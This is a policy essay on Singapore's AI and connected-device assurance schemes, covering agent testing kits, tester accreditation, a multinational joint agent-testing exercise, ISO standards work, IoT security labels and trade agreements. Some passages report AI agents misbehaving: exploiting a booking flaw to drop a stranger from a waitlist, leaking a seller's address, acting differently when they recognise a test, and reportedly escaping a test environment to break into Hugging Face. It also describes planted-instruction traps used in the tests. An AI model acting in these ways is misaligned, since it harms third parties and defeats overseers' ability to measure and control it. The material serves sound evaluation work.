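| NIST framework | Demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable, and documents where that result may not hold |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Defines and documents how it verifies and validates the system, with criteria for using those measures |
| AI Verify | Runs technical tests, such as the one for robustness, and keeps evidence of its process |

A company that has done the work in the last row can reuse much of the evidence for the other two, which saves a Singapore exporter some money. The match is loose, though. A company could satisfy the ISO requirement with a test that AI Verify doesn't contain, and a company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still has to pay an auditor.

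A crosswalk is a way to avoid rewording requirements, and neither side had to change its text. NIST and Singapore produced theirs together, but it maps requirements that already existed. For the ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk, the Foundation matched the standard's controls to AI Verify's process checks. Wael William Diab, who chairs SC 42, welcomed it as a sign of "the growing number of countries that are leveraging ISO/IEC 42001", so it is evidence of ISO's reach more than Singapore's. A crosswalk would meet the test of influence only if NIST or ISO had reworded a requirement to fit AI Verify.

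### A test that follows the agent's steps

IMDA's first testing kit, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, was for applications built on language models, such as chatbots. The 2025 consultation draft covered made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks and hostile prompts. The version IMDA released in January 2026 added bias in decisions. Agents appeared in the kit only under future work.

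The kit for agents followed on 14 October 2026. AsiaOne lists its four steps as identifying risks, designing tests, analysing the results and logs, and monitoring and retesting. Testers can mostly judge a chatbot by its answer, but with an agent they also have to examine the steps that led to it. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that the kit covers the tools an agent used, the information it opened, the decisions it made, whether it kept to its permissions and whether the safeguards worked.

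Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, gave an example that shows why. Someone in Australia told an agent to book a gym class, and the agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. The agent did well if judged only by whether it advanced its user's booking.

A tester who applied the four steps before release might have caught this:

1. Identify the risks. The agent can read class lists and change bookings. It might book the wrong class or reveal the user's details, but the worst likely harm is that it changes a booking that belongs to somebody else.
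2. Design the tests. The tester builds a copy of the booking system with a full class, a waitlist and a deliberate flaw: the cancel command works on anybody's booking. The agent's instruction is to get the user into the class. It passes if it joins the waitlist or reports that the class is full. It fails if it touches another member's booking, even if it puts things right afterwards.
3. Analyse the results and logs. The agent's last message might be "You have moved up the waitlist", which looks like success. The log shows a cancel command with another member's number in it. It may also show near misses, such as an agent that tried the command and got an error.
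4. Monitor and retest. Once the agent is in use, an alarm goes off whenever it names another member's booking. The tester repeats the whole exercise when the developer changes the model or the gym changes its software.

The second step needs many runs, because an agent may behave differently each time. If it exploits the flaw in one run out of 50, the chance of never seeing this in *n* independent runs is 0.98 to the power *n*. That chance is 82 per cent for ten runs, and the tester needs about 150 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

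Even a careful tester can only test for risks they have thought of, and few people would have listed "removes a stranger from a waitlist" before it happened. Ng's other examples add to the list. Meta's Muse agent, handling a sale on Facebook Marketplace in Canada, gave a buyer the seller's home address and arranged a visit without telling the seller. Ng also cited the OpenAI agent's breach in Australia. The café chain and the exporter can ask for a test, but the gym member and the Australian government could not have, because they had no agreement with the agent's owner.

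IMDA consulted more than 20 companies on the kit, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel, Singapore's largest telecommunications company. As with the governance framework, some of those companies sell the agents that others will test with the kit. The kit is voluntary, and IMDA plans to update it as practice changes.

### Accrediting the testers

The AI Tester Accreditation Programme is meant to help companies that lack a testing team and may struggle to tell good outside testers from bad ones. Josephine Teo announced it on 18 May, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). The first five firms, named on the day the agent kit came out, are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Knovel is the consultancy that tested the property company CDL's agent for leaks between users.

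The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, written before the programme launched, sets out the criteria for accrediting testing firms. The Foundation assesses a firm's technical skill against guidelines such as IMDA's kit for language-model applications, and also considers its track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. It covers only particular kinds of testing, so a firm accredited to test for biased answers may not be accredited to test a payment agent.

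Accreditation applies to the tester, not the agent. The Foundation warns that it does not guarantee that a tested system is safe, and that a test does not cover later changes. It also excludes "integration risks with third-party systems" from assessments. That exclusion matters little for a chatbot on a company's own website, but the café chain's agent exists to deal with other companies' systems, so the exporter would get a report that omits much of what it wants to know.

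The exporter would also have to decide whether to trust a tester that the café chain chose and paid. Accreditation helps if the exporter has heard of the programme, but PwC's name is probably more trusted in Vietnam at present than the Foundation's. An agreement between governments to accept each other's testers would help more, and Singapore has such agreements for the security labels on connected devices. The Foundation's description mentions none for AI testers. The Foundation also expects applicants to commit to doing business in Singapore, which a good testing firm in Hanoi might not think worthwhile.

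### Nine languages and two agents

Before governments can accept each other's test results, they need to know whether the same test gives the same answer in different countries. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to find out by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies. The network had already run two exercises on language models, and this third one tested agents. The participants were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Commission.

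Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK's institute led those on cybersecurity. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists Japan as a third leader. For fraud and leaks, the network used 156 tasks, originally in English and translated into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks asked for something harmful. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a planted instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. A third kind could go wrong by accident, for instance when the user told the agent to email a person who shared a name with another contact.

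The network tested two models as agents but did not name them. Singapore ran both on Moonshot with simulated tools, and people then assessed what the agents had done.

| | Larger, closed model | Smaller, open-weights model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate in the worst language | about 33% | about 14% |
| Pass rate in the best language | about 57% | about 35% |
| Average | about 46% | about 23% |

In the previous exercise, which used conversations, the best pass rates reached about 99 per cent. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the drop only weakly suggests that agents are harder to keep safe than chatbots.

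An agent with a pass rate of 46 per cent did not necessarily do harm in the other 54 per cent of tasks, because it also failed if it refused a harmless request or, on some harmless tasks, if it couldn't work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. A clumsy agent can therefore score as badly as a dangerous one, and Seah and colleagues recommend reporting a separate rate for each kind of task.

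Comparing languages was harder still. The institutes had to decide which parts of a tool's code to translate, and sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, which then failed. Annotators disagreed about what counted as harm, such as whether it is acceptable to send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. The samples were also small. With 156 tasks and a pass rate near 46 per cent, the margin of error is roughly 8 percentage points either way, if the tasks are independent, so a five-point gap between two languages means little. The 24-point gap between the larger model's best and worst languages is too wide to be chance, but bad translations may explain part of it.

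The network also tried using other language models as judges, which would make testing much cheaper. One judge's marks differed from the human markers' on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23 to 41 per cent. Both were usually too lenient. In one task the agent had to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. The differences were largest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A country whose language AI models handle poorly should avoid relying on automated marking, and it has the most reason to send people to an exercise like this.

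For cybersecurity, the UK institute, Australia and the EU's AI Office (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025) tested two open models on hacking puzzles, varying the settings to see which ones mattered. Most didn't, including the wording of the prompt and the removal of individual tools. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Both models did far worse on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level puzzles, than on the 79 tasks of the easier Intercode. Two countries using different benchmarks could therefore test the same agent competently and publish very different scores.

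Each model had ten attempts at every puzzle, and results varied between attempts. On Intercode, one model was inconsistent on 57 per cent of the puzzles, solving them on some attempts and failing on others, and the other was inconsistent on 49 per cent. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The fraud and leakage results, by contrast, come from a single run for each model in each language. An agreed minimum of five attempts is the sort of rule that would let one country rely on another's test results.

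### The route into ISO

According to AI Singapore's *AI Standards*, a national technical committee formed in July 2019 represents Singapore as a participating member of SC 42 and contributed to an ISO/IEC report on uses of AI. Singapore's most ambitious effort in SC 42 is ISO/IEC 42119-8, part of a series on testing AI.

SC 42 opened its 17th plenary on 20 April 2026 in Singapore. It was the first held in Southeast Asia. The hosts, IMDA and EnterpriseSG (the government agency responsible for national standards), expected more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts to attend, according to their joint announcement, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). They also announced that Singapore had put forward part 8, which they called the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI.

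*Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework* (Galvez, 2026) reports that Ng told the meeting that standard-setting "cannot afford to move at a glacial pace". Part 8 itself could take years. *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a page from the Serbian standards body ISS, shows that the proposal had reached the end of its ballot stage by 10 June 2025, ten months before the announcement. *Artificial intelligence*, a record from the German standards body DIN, gives 12 September 2025 as the start of the project. In June 2026 ISO still listed it at stage 20.00, the stage for newly registered projects. If the work took the full 36 months that ISO allows, it would reach its final approval stage in September 2028.

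Part 8 is planned as a technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects that are still developing, rather than a full International Standard. The rest of the series has moved ahead independently. ISO published part 2, an overview of testing AI systems, in November 2025 (ISO, 2025), and part 3, on verification and validation, was in final draft in 2026 (ISO, 2026). ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* shows that part 7, on red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, was already a registered project in April 2025. Others had therefore begun work on one of part 8's two main methods before Singapore's proposal passed. Singapore's addition is to combine red teaming with benchmarking, the scoring of answers to a fixed set of questions, for generative AI in particular.

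The British standards body, BSI, published the proposal for comment as *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*. Part 8 will cover systems that take text and return text, and the proposal never mentions agents. It does cite the network's first two joint exercises, and it names Moonshot as a testing tool alongside the UK institute's Inspect. Singapore's practice has therefore reached an international committee's documents, which is further than the governance framework for agents has got outside ASEAN.

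How much of that practice will survive depends partly on who edits the standard. SC 42 usually backs a named project editor when it asks for a ballot. At its October 2024 meeting, it supported Wanzhong Ma of China as editor of a proposal on describing machine-learning models, although the UK and the United States objected (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). Neither ISO's public entry for part 8 nor the April announcement includes the editor's name. A group that SC 42 shares with the software engineering committee is responsible for the work, which has to fit around existing projects on language processing, so the final text will have many authors.

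The published specification will allow a fair test of Singapore's influence. If a passage closely follows IMDA's kit for language-model applications, and neither part 7 nor another country's comments contained it first, Singapore can claim credit for it. Singapore's proposal of the project is weaker evidence because, according to the proposal, model developers were asking for a standard, and another country might have proposed one instead. The hosts and ANSI also used the plenary week to train standards officials from other ASEAN states. If those officials start attending SC 42, Singapore may find allies there, which would be a slow way to build collective power in Long's sense.

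### Who decides what counts as a pass

Singapore has put so much into testing partly because a test can settle what a standard leaves vague. If a standard requires that an agent "protects sensitive information", somebody still has to decide whether sending an unredacted file to a doctor is a breach. Suppose an agent handles 80 of 100 tasks safely, fails 10 and does something debatable in the other 10. If a buyer requires a score of 85, the agent passes with 90 when the debatable cases count as safe and fails with 80 when they don't. The person who writes the marking guide therefore has more say over that agent than the committee that wrote the requirement.

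In the joint exercise, Singapore's institute wrote the annotation guides, ran the fraud and leakage tests on its own software and led the analysis. Kenya, which has few large AI companies, wrote ten of the fraud tasks. Thirteen more came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark built mainly by researchers at ETH Zurich in Switzerland, another small open economy. These countries could contribute without a large market or a seat on a board because they had people who could write good tests and share them freely.

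But a testing standard has power only if somebody acts on the results, as regulators do with crash tests. No government took an agent off the market because of the joint exercise, and the network described the exercise's purpose as learning how to test. Part 8 would also leave the most contentious choices open. The proposal excludes specific quantities, such as a minimum number of prompts, so one laboratory could use 50 prompts and another 500 while both followed the standard. The first would have about a 61 per cent chance of missing a flaw that appears once in 100 prompts, and the second less than a 1 per cent chance.

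Leaving the numbers out makes sense because agent tests go out of date quickly. The two models in the joint exercise were on the market by mid-2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the agents a café chain can buy in December 2026. Once most agents pass a set of tasks, the results no longer show which agents are better, and developers may have trained on the answers. IMDA can replace an outdated example in its kit within months, but an ISO committee can't, so it makes sense for ISO to describe the method and for institutes to keep supplying new tasks. Under that arrangement, a small state's lasting influence would come more from the people who write tests year after year than from one published specification.

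Agents that recognise a test are a harder problem. In the joint exercise, one agent was told to invent an identity and use it to apply for an American social security number. It did so, then advised the user to run "such simulations responsibly and ethically". Seah and colleagues counted at least two such cases in English for the larger model and five for the smaller one. Unrealistic tools explain many of these cases, but not the social security application. These agents behaved worse because they thought nothing was real. An agent could also behave better in a test than at work, and its score would then be too high. Either way, the score measures the agent's conduct in tests, while the exporter wants to know how it behaves at work.

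Seah and colleagues recommend more realistic tools, which would help but would also make testing more dangerous. The exercise used simulated tools so that the agents could not hurt anybody, and Chee reports that in July OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environment and broke into the AI software repository Hugging Face. A small institute that connects an agent to live systems takes on a risk that its budget may not cover. Logs from agents at work, which the fourth step of IMDA's kit calls for, avoid part of the problem because there is no staged test for an agent to notice, but only the company that runs the agent has them.

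The last difficulty is that developers control access to closed models. A developer can let an institute test a model before release, delay the testing, or limit which versions and settings the institute sees, and Singapore's market is too small for it to insist on fuller access. On 12 June 2026 IMDA signed a memorandum with Microsoft on testing frontier models. The two will exchange best practices and governance frameworks, according to *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026). CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026) reports that both sides argued AI is moving faster than any single organisation can manage. That is probably true, but the arrangement still depends on Microsoft finding it useful.

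Testing the finished application avoids much of this problem. France's institute needed nobody's permission to run part of its variation of the joint test on a model it hosted itself. The café chain also doesn't need permission from Microsoft or Google to let Knovel try to trick its purchasing agent. The chain owns the agent's instructions, permissions and logs, where many of the faults that would worry an exporter lie. A tester without access to the model may not learn why the agent failed, or whether the developer's next update will bring the fault back. But the tester can still give an exporter or a bank useful evidence, such as that the agent, with its current permissions, paid a false invoice in three of 200 runs.

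## Singapore's security label for connected devices

Singapore began putting security labels on home routers and other connected devices in 2020, well before it published anything on AI agents. Five other governments have since agreed to recognize the label to some extent, and ISO has published a standard developed from a Singapore text. The scheme therefore has a longer record abroad than Singapore's work on agents, but that record is mixed.

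The danger of poorly protected devices became obvious in 2016, when attackers used software called Mirai to take over routers and cameras and cut off much of the internet on the US East Coast. Buyers had no way to tell a well-protected camera from a badly protected one, as the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) explains in *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*. (IoT, the Internet of Things, means everyday devices with a network connection.) CSA launched the scheme on 7 October 2020 for Wi-Fi routers and smart-home hubs, and in January 2021 opened it to door locks, lights, printers and all other consumer IoT devices.

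### What the four levels test

The label shows one to four asterisks. The fees below are those that the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) itself has charged since April 2025, from its *CLS(IoT) Updates*.

| Level | What the maker has to show | How the laboratory checks | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No universal default password, a way to report flaws, and software updates | Reviews the maker's declaration | S$57 |
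| 2 | All mandatory requirements of the European standard EN 303 645 | Reviews the maker's declaration | S$142 |
| 3 | A secure development process, and software without known exploitable flaws | Also scans the software | S$633 |
| 4 | Resistance to common attacks | Also attacks the finished device | S$2,347 |

Suppose a Taiwanese company wants a four-asterisk security label for a home camera. Under the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CLS(IoT) Scheme Specifications* (2025), it first fills in a declaration, with screenshots or other evidence for each requirement. An approved laboratory gives a verdict, with reasons, on every clause. The company also submits the camera's internal software and phone app, a list of their components, and a hash of each file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Any change to the file changes the hash, so anyone can later check which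 version the laboratory examined.

The laboratory then scans the software with automated tools, which takes three to five working days. It looks for coding errors, components with publicly known flaws, passwords written into the code, and malware. The tools raise many false alarms, and the company can leave a finding unfixed if the laboratory agrees that it is harmless. The company fixes the rest, and the laboratory scans again.

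For Level 4, the laboratory also attacks the camera itself. The testing should take no more than 15 working days, and the testers must spend at least four of them on attacks they devise themselves. The camera passes if they find no critical or significant weakness. CSA reviews the results with the laboratory, can ask for more tests, and keeps one camera in case someone reports a flaw later. If CSA is satisfied, it issues a label with the level and a registration number. Digital Watch's *Singapore announces IoT cybersecurity labeling scheme* reported at the launch that a label lasts as long as the maker supplies security updates, up to three years.

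CSA is modest about what even four asterisks prove. The device should withstand a "basic attacker", but a skilled one may still get in.

### Where the requirements came from

Most of the label's security requirements originated outside Singapore. The first two levels rely on EN 303 645, a consumer device standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). The edition that CSA cites came out in June 2020, four months before the label launched.

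Finland and the UK have a stronger claim than Singapore to have shaped that standard, EN 303 645. Finland's communications agency, Traficom, took an active part in drafting it and began issuing its own security label in 2019. The UK government's *UK setting global benchmark on cyber standards, boosting growth and protecting consumers* describes countries that use the standard as following Britain's example. That is a government press release and not a neutral source, but Singapore's own documents clearly show that the requirements came from Europe.

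Singapore later moved closer to the European standard. At launch, Level 2 required makers to design products with security in mind. On 20 October 2022, CSA changed Level 2 to cover every mandatory requirement in EN 303 645 and moved the development process to Level 3. It signed its first recognition agreement with Germany the same day, and Germany accepts labels from Level 2 upwards. The timing suggests that CSA changed Level 2 partly so that Germany could accept it.

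Singapore's own contribution was the four-step scale, along with the procedures for issuing labels and matching them to other countries' labels.

### What each partner accepts

| Partner | In effect | What a Singapore label earns there | What the partner's product earns in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 2021 to July 2025 | Level 3 or 4 met the Finnish label's requirements | Level 3 |
| Germany | Signed October 2022, renewed 2024 | Level 2 or above meets the German label's requirements | Level 2 |
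| South Korea | January 2025 | Level 3 or above counts as Korea's Basic level | Level 3, for Basic or above |
| United Kingdom | January 2026 | Any level counts as compliance with the product security law | A simpler application for Level 1 |
| Japan | June 2026 | Any level earns partial credit towards Japan's lowest level | A simpler application for Level 1 |

The terms of recognition depend on each partner's own checks. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) explains that Finland accepted only the top two levels because its own label required independent laboratory tests. South Korea also requires such tests at every level. CSA's partners also include an industry group, the Connectivity Standards Alliance, with which it signed a similar arrangement in March 2024.

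Britain's agreement is the most valuable to a manufacturer because it covers a legal requirement instead of another voluntary label. British law requires a consumer device to have no universal default password and to come with information on how to report a flaw and how long security updates will last. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs MOU with the United Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition* (2025) treats these requirements as equivalent to Level 1. A Level 4 label therefore gives a manufacturer no more benefit in Britain than a Level 1 label.

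Singapore and Japan recognise each other's labels only in part. The *Memorandum of Cooperation on Mutual Recognition of Internet-of-Things Security Schemes* (2026), signed by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore and Japan's economy ministry (METI), compares the two lowest levels requirement by requirement. Singapore's Level 1 fully covers seven of Japan's 16 requirements, partly covers three and does not cover the other six. Japan's label fully covers 12 of Singapore's 13 general requirements and partly covers the last. Applicants supply evidence only for the requirements that are not fully covered.

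A Singapore label saves a maker some of the work of getting a Japanese one, but not all of it. According to IPA's *Regarding Mutual Recognition Application for Singapore CLS & JC-STAR* (2026), it cuts the Japanese application fee from 198,000 to 140,000 yen. A maker with a Japanese label pays S$51 for a Singapore one and does not need to use a laboratory. The mutual recognition memorandum isn't legally binding, and either side can leave it with six months' notice.

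Manufacturers cannot chain these agreements together. Under the rules in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CLS(IoT) for Manufacturers*, a company that obtained its Singapore label by showing a Finnish one could not use the Singapore label to obtain a German one. This prevents a company from using one country's weak test to get labels in countries that have not agreed to accept it, but it also means that every pair of countries has to negotiate separately.

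### Why a manufacturer applies in so small a market

Wi-Fi routers must have at least a Level 1 label to be sold for use in Singapore, while the label is voluntary for other devices. Households could keep their old routers, so labelled ones came into use gradually as people bought replacements.

Compulsory labelling gave the scheme a steady supply of applicants that a voluntary label in a country of six million might never have attracted. It also lowered the cost of the next label, because a router company that has gathered the evidence for Singapore can reuse it in Britain at little extra expense. In a presentation on ETSI's website, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore gave three Asus routers as examples of products that received Finland's label after Singapore's. Philips' Hue Bridge, which controls smart lights, and five products from the Finnish company Polar received Finland's label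 first and then Singapore's.

Low fees were part of the label's appeal to makers of cameras or door locks. CSA waived its application fees for the first year, and in 2025 it cut them for Levels 2 to 4. The label also lets manufacturers prove to shoppers that their products are secure, when shoppers would otherwise see only the price and features. That benefit may not justify weeks of laboratory work to sell in Singapore alone, so foreign recognition matters more at the higher levels.

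By October 2025, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore had received applications for over 950 products and labelled more than 800. Applications had passed 1,000 by March 2026, according to the agency's *Singapore Signs Memorandum of Cooperation with Japan on Mutual Recognition* (2026). These totals overstate voluntary demand because they include routers whose makers had to apply. The number of products that used a Singapore label to enter another market would be a better measure of influence, but the announcements of these totals do not give it.

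Singapore is raising the compulsory level. CAICT, a Chinese research institute that tracks foreign regulation, reports that routers will need Level 2 by the end of 2027. Every new router sold in Singapore would then meet the level that Germany accepts.

### From a Singapore text to ISO/IEC 27404

In 2021 Singapore set out its approach to security labels for consumer devices in a national document, TR 91. In 2025 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27404, an international framework for such labels. IsecT, which publishes a guide to information security standards, describes TR 91 as the "original basis or donor content" for the international framework, edited to suit the ISO style.

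SC 27, the joint ISO/IEC subcommittee for information security, developed the standard. ISO put a full draft to a 12-week ballot in December 2024 (ISO, 2024) and published the first edition in October 2025 (ISO, 2025). The draft defined a "Universal Cybersecurity Labelling Framework", but the published scope omits the word "universal".

ISO/IEC 27404 does not prescribe Singapore's four levels. Its annexes give examples of both labels with several levels and labels that a product either has or lacks. Another annex explains how to decide whether two countries' labels are equivalent, a problem Singapore had been working through with one partner after another. This flexibility makes the standard easier for national bodies to approve, but also means that it requires less of them.

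The evidence of Singapore's influence is stronger here than for any of its work on agents, because it contributed text at the start of a process that produced an international standard. Most of this evidence comes from one commentator, and the ISO drafts that could confirm it are not public. The claim of influence also covers only how labels work, since Singapore took the underlying security requirements from ETSI.

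It is harder to show that anybody uses the standard, which is only a year old. The closest match to Singapore's scheme is a pilot label that Australia announced in September 2026. Information Age's *Smart devices get cyber safety rating* (2026) lists four levels, which rise from basic protections such as unique passwords to stronger technical safeguards, secure design and finally penetration tests. These levels are almost the same as Singapore's. Australia may have copied them directly or found them through ISO. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore renews MoU with Australia to enhance Cyber Security Cooperation* shows that the two governments had already agreed to work on recognising each other's labels. Large technology companies had not joined the Australian pilot when it was announced.

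### Finland's label and the European market

Finland had a head start on Singapore. It began developing its label in late 2018 and piloted it with Polar and two other companies, according to The European's *Finland becomes the first European country to certify safe smart devices*. Although Finland had laboratory testing and a friendly partner in Singapore, and had contributed to the European standard, it closed the label on 31 July 2025.

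EU security rules for internet-connected radio equipment took effect the next day, according to Product Compliance Institute's *repeal of Delegated Regulation supplementing the Radio Equipment Directive* (2025). A manufacturer that must meet EU rules to sell anywhere in the EU market has much less reason to pay for a voluntary Finnish label as well. The dates alone don't prove that this was why Finland stopped, but they fit Drezner's account of large markets very well. Singapore's first recognition agreement lost its purpose because of a decision Singapore had no part in.

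Finland kept some influence after its label disappeared. Traficom had helped to draft the EU rules as well as the ETSI standard, and parts of its work now affect products across the EU. As an EU member, Finland could take part in rule-making that is closed to Singapore.

Germany's label could lose value in the same way. Traficom (2026) notes that the Cyber Resilience Act, a wider EU law on the security of digital products, applies in full from 11 December 2027. Singapore's routers are due to reach the level Germany accepts at about the same time. From then on, it will matter more to their makers whether the EU accepts any of Singapore's evidence under the Act.

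### Beyond one partner at a time

Singapore took five years to conclude five bilateral agreements. In October 2025 it hosted the first meeting of the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative, whose eleven founding members are Australia, Brunei, Britain, Canada, Finland, Germany, Hungary, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Joint Statement on the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative* (2025) argued that a joint framework would be more efficient than further bilateral deals.

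The European Commission joined at the initiative's fifth conference on 4 November 2026. Its membership is probably Singapore's best route to the EU market, since the Commission proposes the laws that are replacing national labels, but it does not guarantee access. The 2025 statement referred to "harmonised security requirements", while the European Commission's *Joint Statement on the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative (GCLI)* (2026) refers to "a common understanding" and to respect for members' own legal frameworks. The Commission's summary mentions neither a shared label nor a duty to accept other members' labels.

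The United States and China are not on the list of members, and each has its own scheme. *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that American officials were still working out the testing rules in October. China's label took effect on 1 July, according to *China Cybersecurity Label for IoT Products* (China Briefing, 2026). A camera maker that sells worldwide may therefore still face at least three sets of rules.

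### What would carry over to AI agents

Singapore wants to repeat this success. In June 2026 it announced a road map for standards and testing, and Gan Kim Yong said the aim was that "assurance earned in one market can be recognised, understood and accepted in another" (Tan, 2026, *Singapore announces new road map to improve standards and conformance capabilities, partnerships*). That month, Singapore also took first steps towards a voluntary "nutrition label" for AI apps (Goh, 2026, *Singapore taking first steps on 'nutrition label' for AI apps*).

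Two parts of Singapore's method should work for agents, and neither requires a large population. Singapore can make a requirement compulsory in one important part of its own market, as it did with routers. For agents, that part could be payments through its banks. It can also compare schemes requirement by requirement, as it did with Japan, so that a foreign tester checks only what the first tester did not cover.

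Singapore has less to build on for AI agents than it had for devices, where it could adopt a European standard that its partners already respected and those partners had their own labels to offer for mutual recognition. No standard for testing agents is as well respected yet, and Singapore named its first accredited AI testers only in October 2026. Mutual recognition would also require a partner country with its own agent tests.

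The biggest difference is how quickly the product changes. The hash ties a camera's test to one version of its software, and although the maker must keep issuing updates, the camera's basic function stays the same. The café chain's purchasing agent can behave quite differently after a change to its model, tools or instructions, and if the model runs on a supplier's computers, the café chain has no file to hash. If the agent gets a new model four times a year, a new tool six times and new instructions every month, a 15-day test after each of these 22 changes would take 330 working days, but a year has only about 250.

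Level 1 suggests a partial solution. Its three requirements cover features that should survive an update. The next version of the camera will still have its own password, a contact for reporting flaws and a way to receive fixes. An agent's label could likewise cover controls outside the model, such as a spending limit that the bank enforces, a log that the agent can't alter and a named person who can shut it down. The owner could then change the model without losing the label if those controls stayed in place. The exporter in Vietnam would know that the café chain's agent can't spend more than S$9,000 on an order, but not whether a hostile message could trick it into spending that much and getting nothing in return.

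## Trade agreements and electronic trade documents

Singapore had to negotiate separately with each country that recognised its device label. Small trading states have also written agreements in groups of a few and left them open to others, hoping that larger countries would join. Singapore did this with Brunei, Chile and New Zealand in 2005, and again with Chile and New Zealand in 2020. It has also backed a United Nations model law on electronic trade documents, which any country can copy into its own statutes.

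### Four small economies and the Trans-Pacific Partnership

Chile, New Zealand and Singapore launched trade talks in 2002. Brunei observed several rounds before joining as a "founding member" with some flexibility over its commitments, according to the WTO Center's *Trans-Pacific Strategic Economic Partnership Agreement* (2011). When the four countries announced the deal in June 2005, they said others could join later, as The Daily Star's *4 nations sign trans-Pacific trade pact* (2005) reported.

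The four countries had fairly little to offer one another. Even in 2024 they had only 31 million people between them, according to *Trans-Pacific Strategic Economic Partnership (P4)*, a page from New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade. New Zealand's goods already entered Singapore tariff-free under an earlier deal. The agreement was more valuable as something bigger economies might join.

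In 2008 the United States joined the four countries' talks on investment and financial services, two subjects that the 2005 agreement had mostly left for later. Those talks grew into negotiations on a new and much larger agreement, the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), which 12 countries signed in February 2016.

Most of the TPP's wording did not come from the four founders. *A Requiem for the Trans-Pacific Partnership* (Polanco Lazo and Gómez Fiedler) cites a comparison of the TPP with 74 trade agreements that TPP members had signed since 1995. On average, nearly 45 per cent of the text of the American agreements reappeared almost word for word in the TPP, compared with close to 30 per cent for Australia, Canada and Peru. American influence was strongest on investment, where about 80 per cent of the earlier American text reappeared, and financial services, where 68 per cent did. The founders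 had written least on these subjects in 2005.

Matching text is imperfect evidence of whose position prevailed. Chile and Singapore had both signed trade agreements with the United States before 2005, so some of the "American" wording was already in their own agreements. But Polanco Lazo and Gómez Fiedler also read the chapters one by one and conclude that the TPP was largely made in America. They notice other countries' influence too, including Chile's but not that of the other three founders.

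The founders may have had more influence on where the negotiation took place and who took part. Even this is uncertain, because the United States already had agreements with several Pacific countries and could have started a regional one itself.

The United States withdrew from the TPP in January 2017, before it took effect. The other 11 countries kept the text as the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which has been in force since December 2018. They suspended 22 provisions, half of them on intellectual property. Many of these were American demands that the others had accepted in return for access to the American market. The rest of the text, including most of the American wording, took effect without the United States. More than half the text of the next US agreement with Mexico and Canada also came from the TPP.

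The CPTPP now has 12 members, and at least eight more countries want to join, according to La Nación's *Mientras Costa Rica frenó su ingreso, ocho países avanzan*. Four small economies started it, but Japan, a far larger economy than any of them, did much to hold the group together after 2017. The founders' own text is a small part of the agreement that applicants would sign.

Small states that want to write rules for AI agents could learn from this that when a large country joins an agreement, it will use its own text to cover any subject the founders left out.

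### What the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement requires

Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed their second open agreement, the *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement* (DEPA), in June 2020, when few trade agreements mentioned AI. Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry publishes the text, which has 16 modules. Ten cover trade documents and payments, digital products, data, cybersecurity, consumer protection, digital identities, emerging technologies, innovation, small companies and inclusion. The other six contain definitions and procedures. Other governments can easily copy a single module into their own agreements, but a country that wants to join DEPA applies to join all of it.

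Some of these subjects do not look like trade policy. *The DEPA at work* (Honey, 2021) explains that rules on data, payments, documents and consumer protection can all affect whether a cross-border sale takes place, and DEPA tries to deal with them together.

Each article's legal force depends on its verb and on whether another member can take a breach to arbitration. The 2020 text combines these two factors in an odd way.

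| Subject | What a member must do | Arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-border data flows | Allow them for business, with exceptions | No |
| Electronic invoicing | Base its measures on international standards, where they exist | Yes |
| Electronic transactions | Maintain a law consistent with the principles of one of two UN texts | Yes |
| Electronic transferable records | Endeavour to adopt the UN model law | Yes |
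| Digital identities | Endeavour to promote interoperability | Yes |
| AI | Endeavour to promote governance frameworks | Yes |

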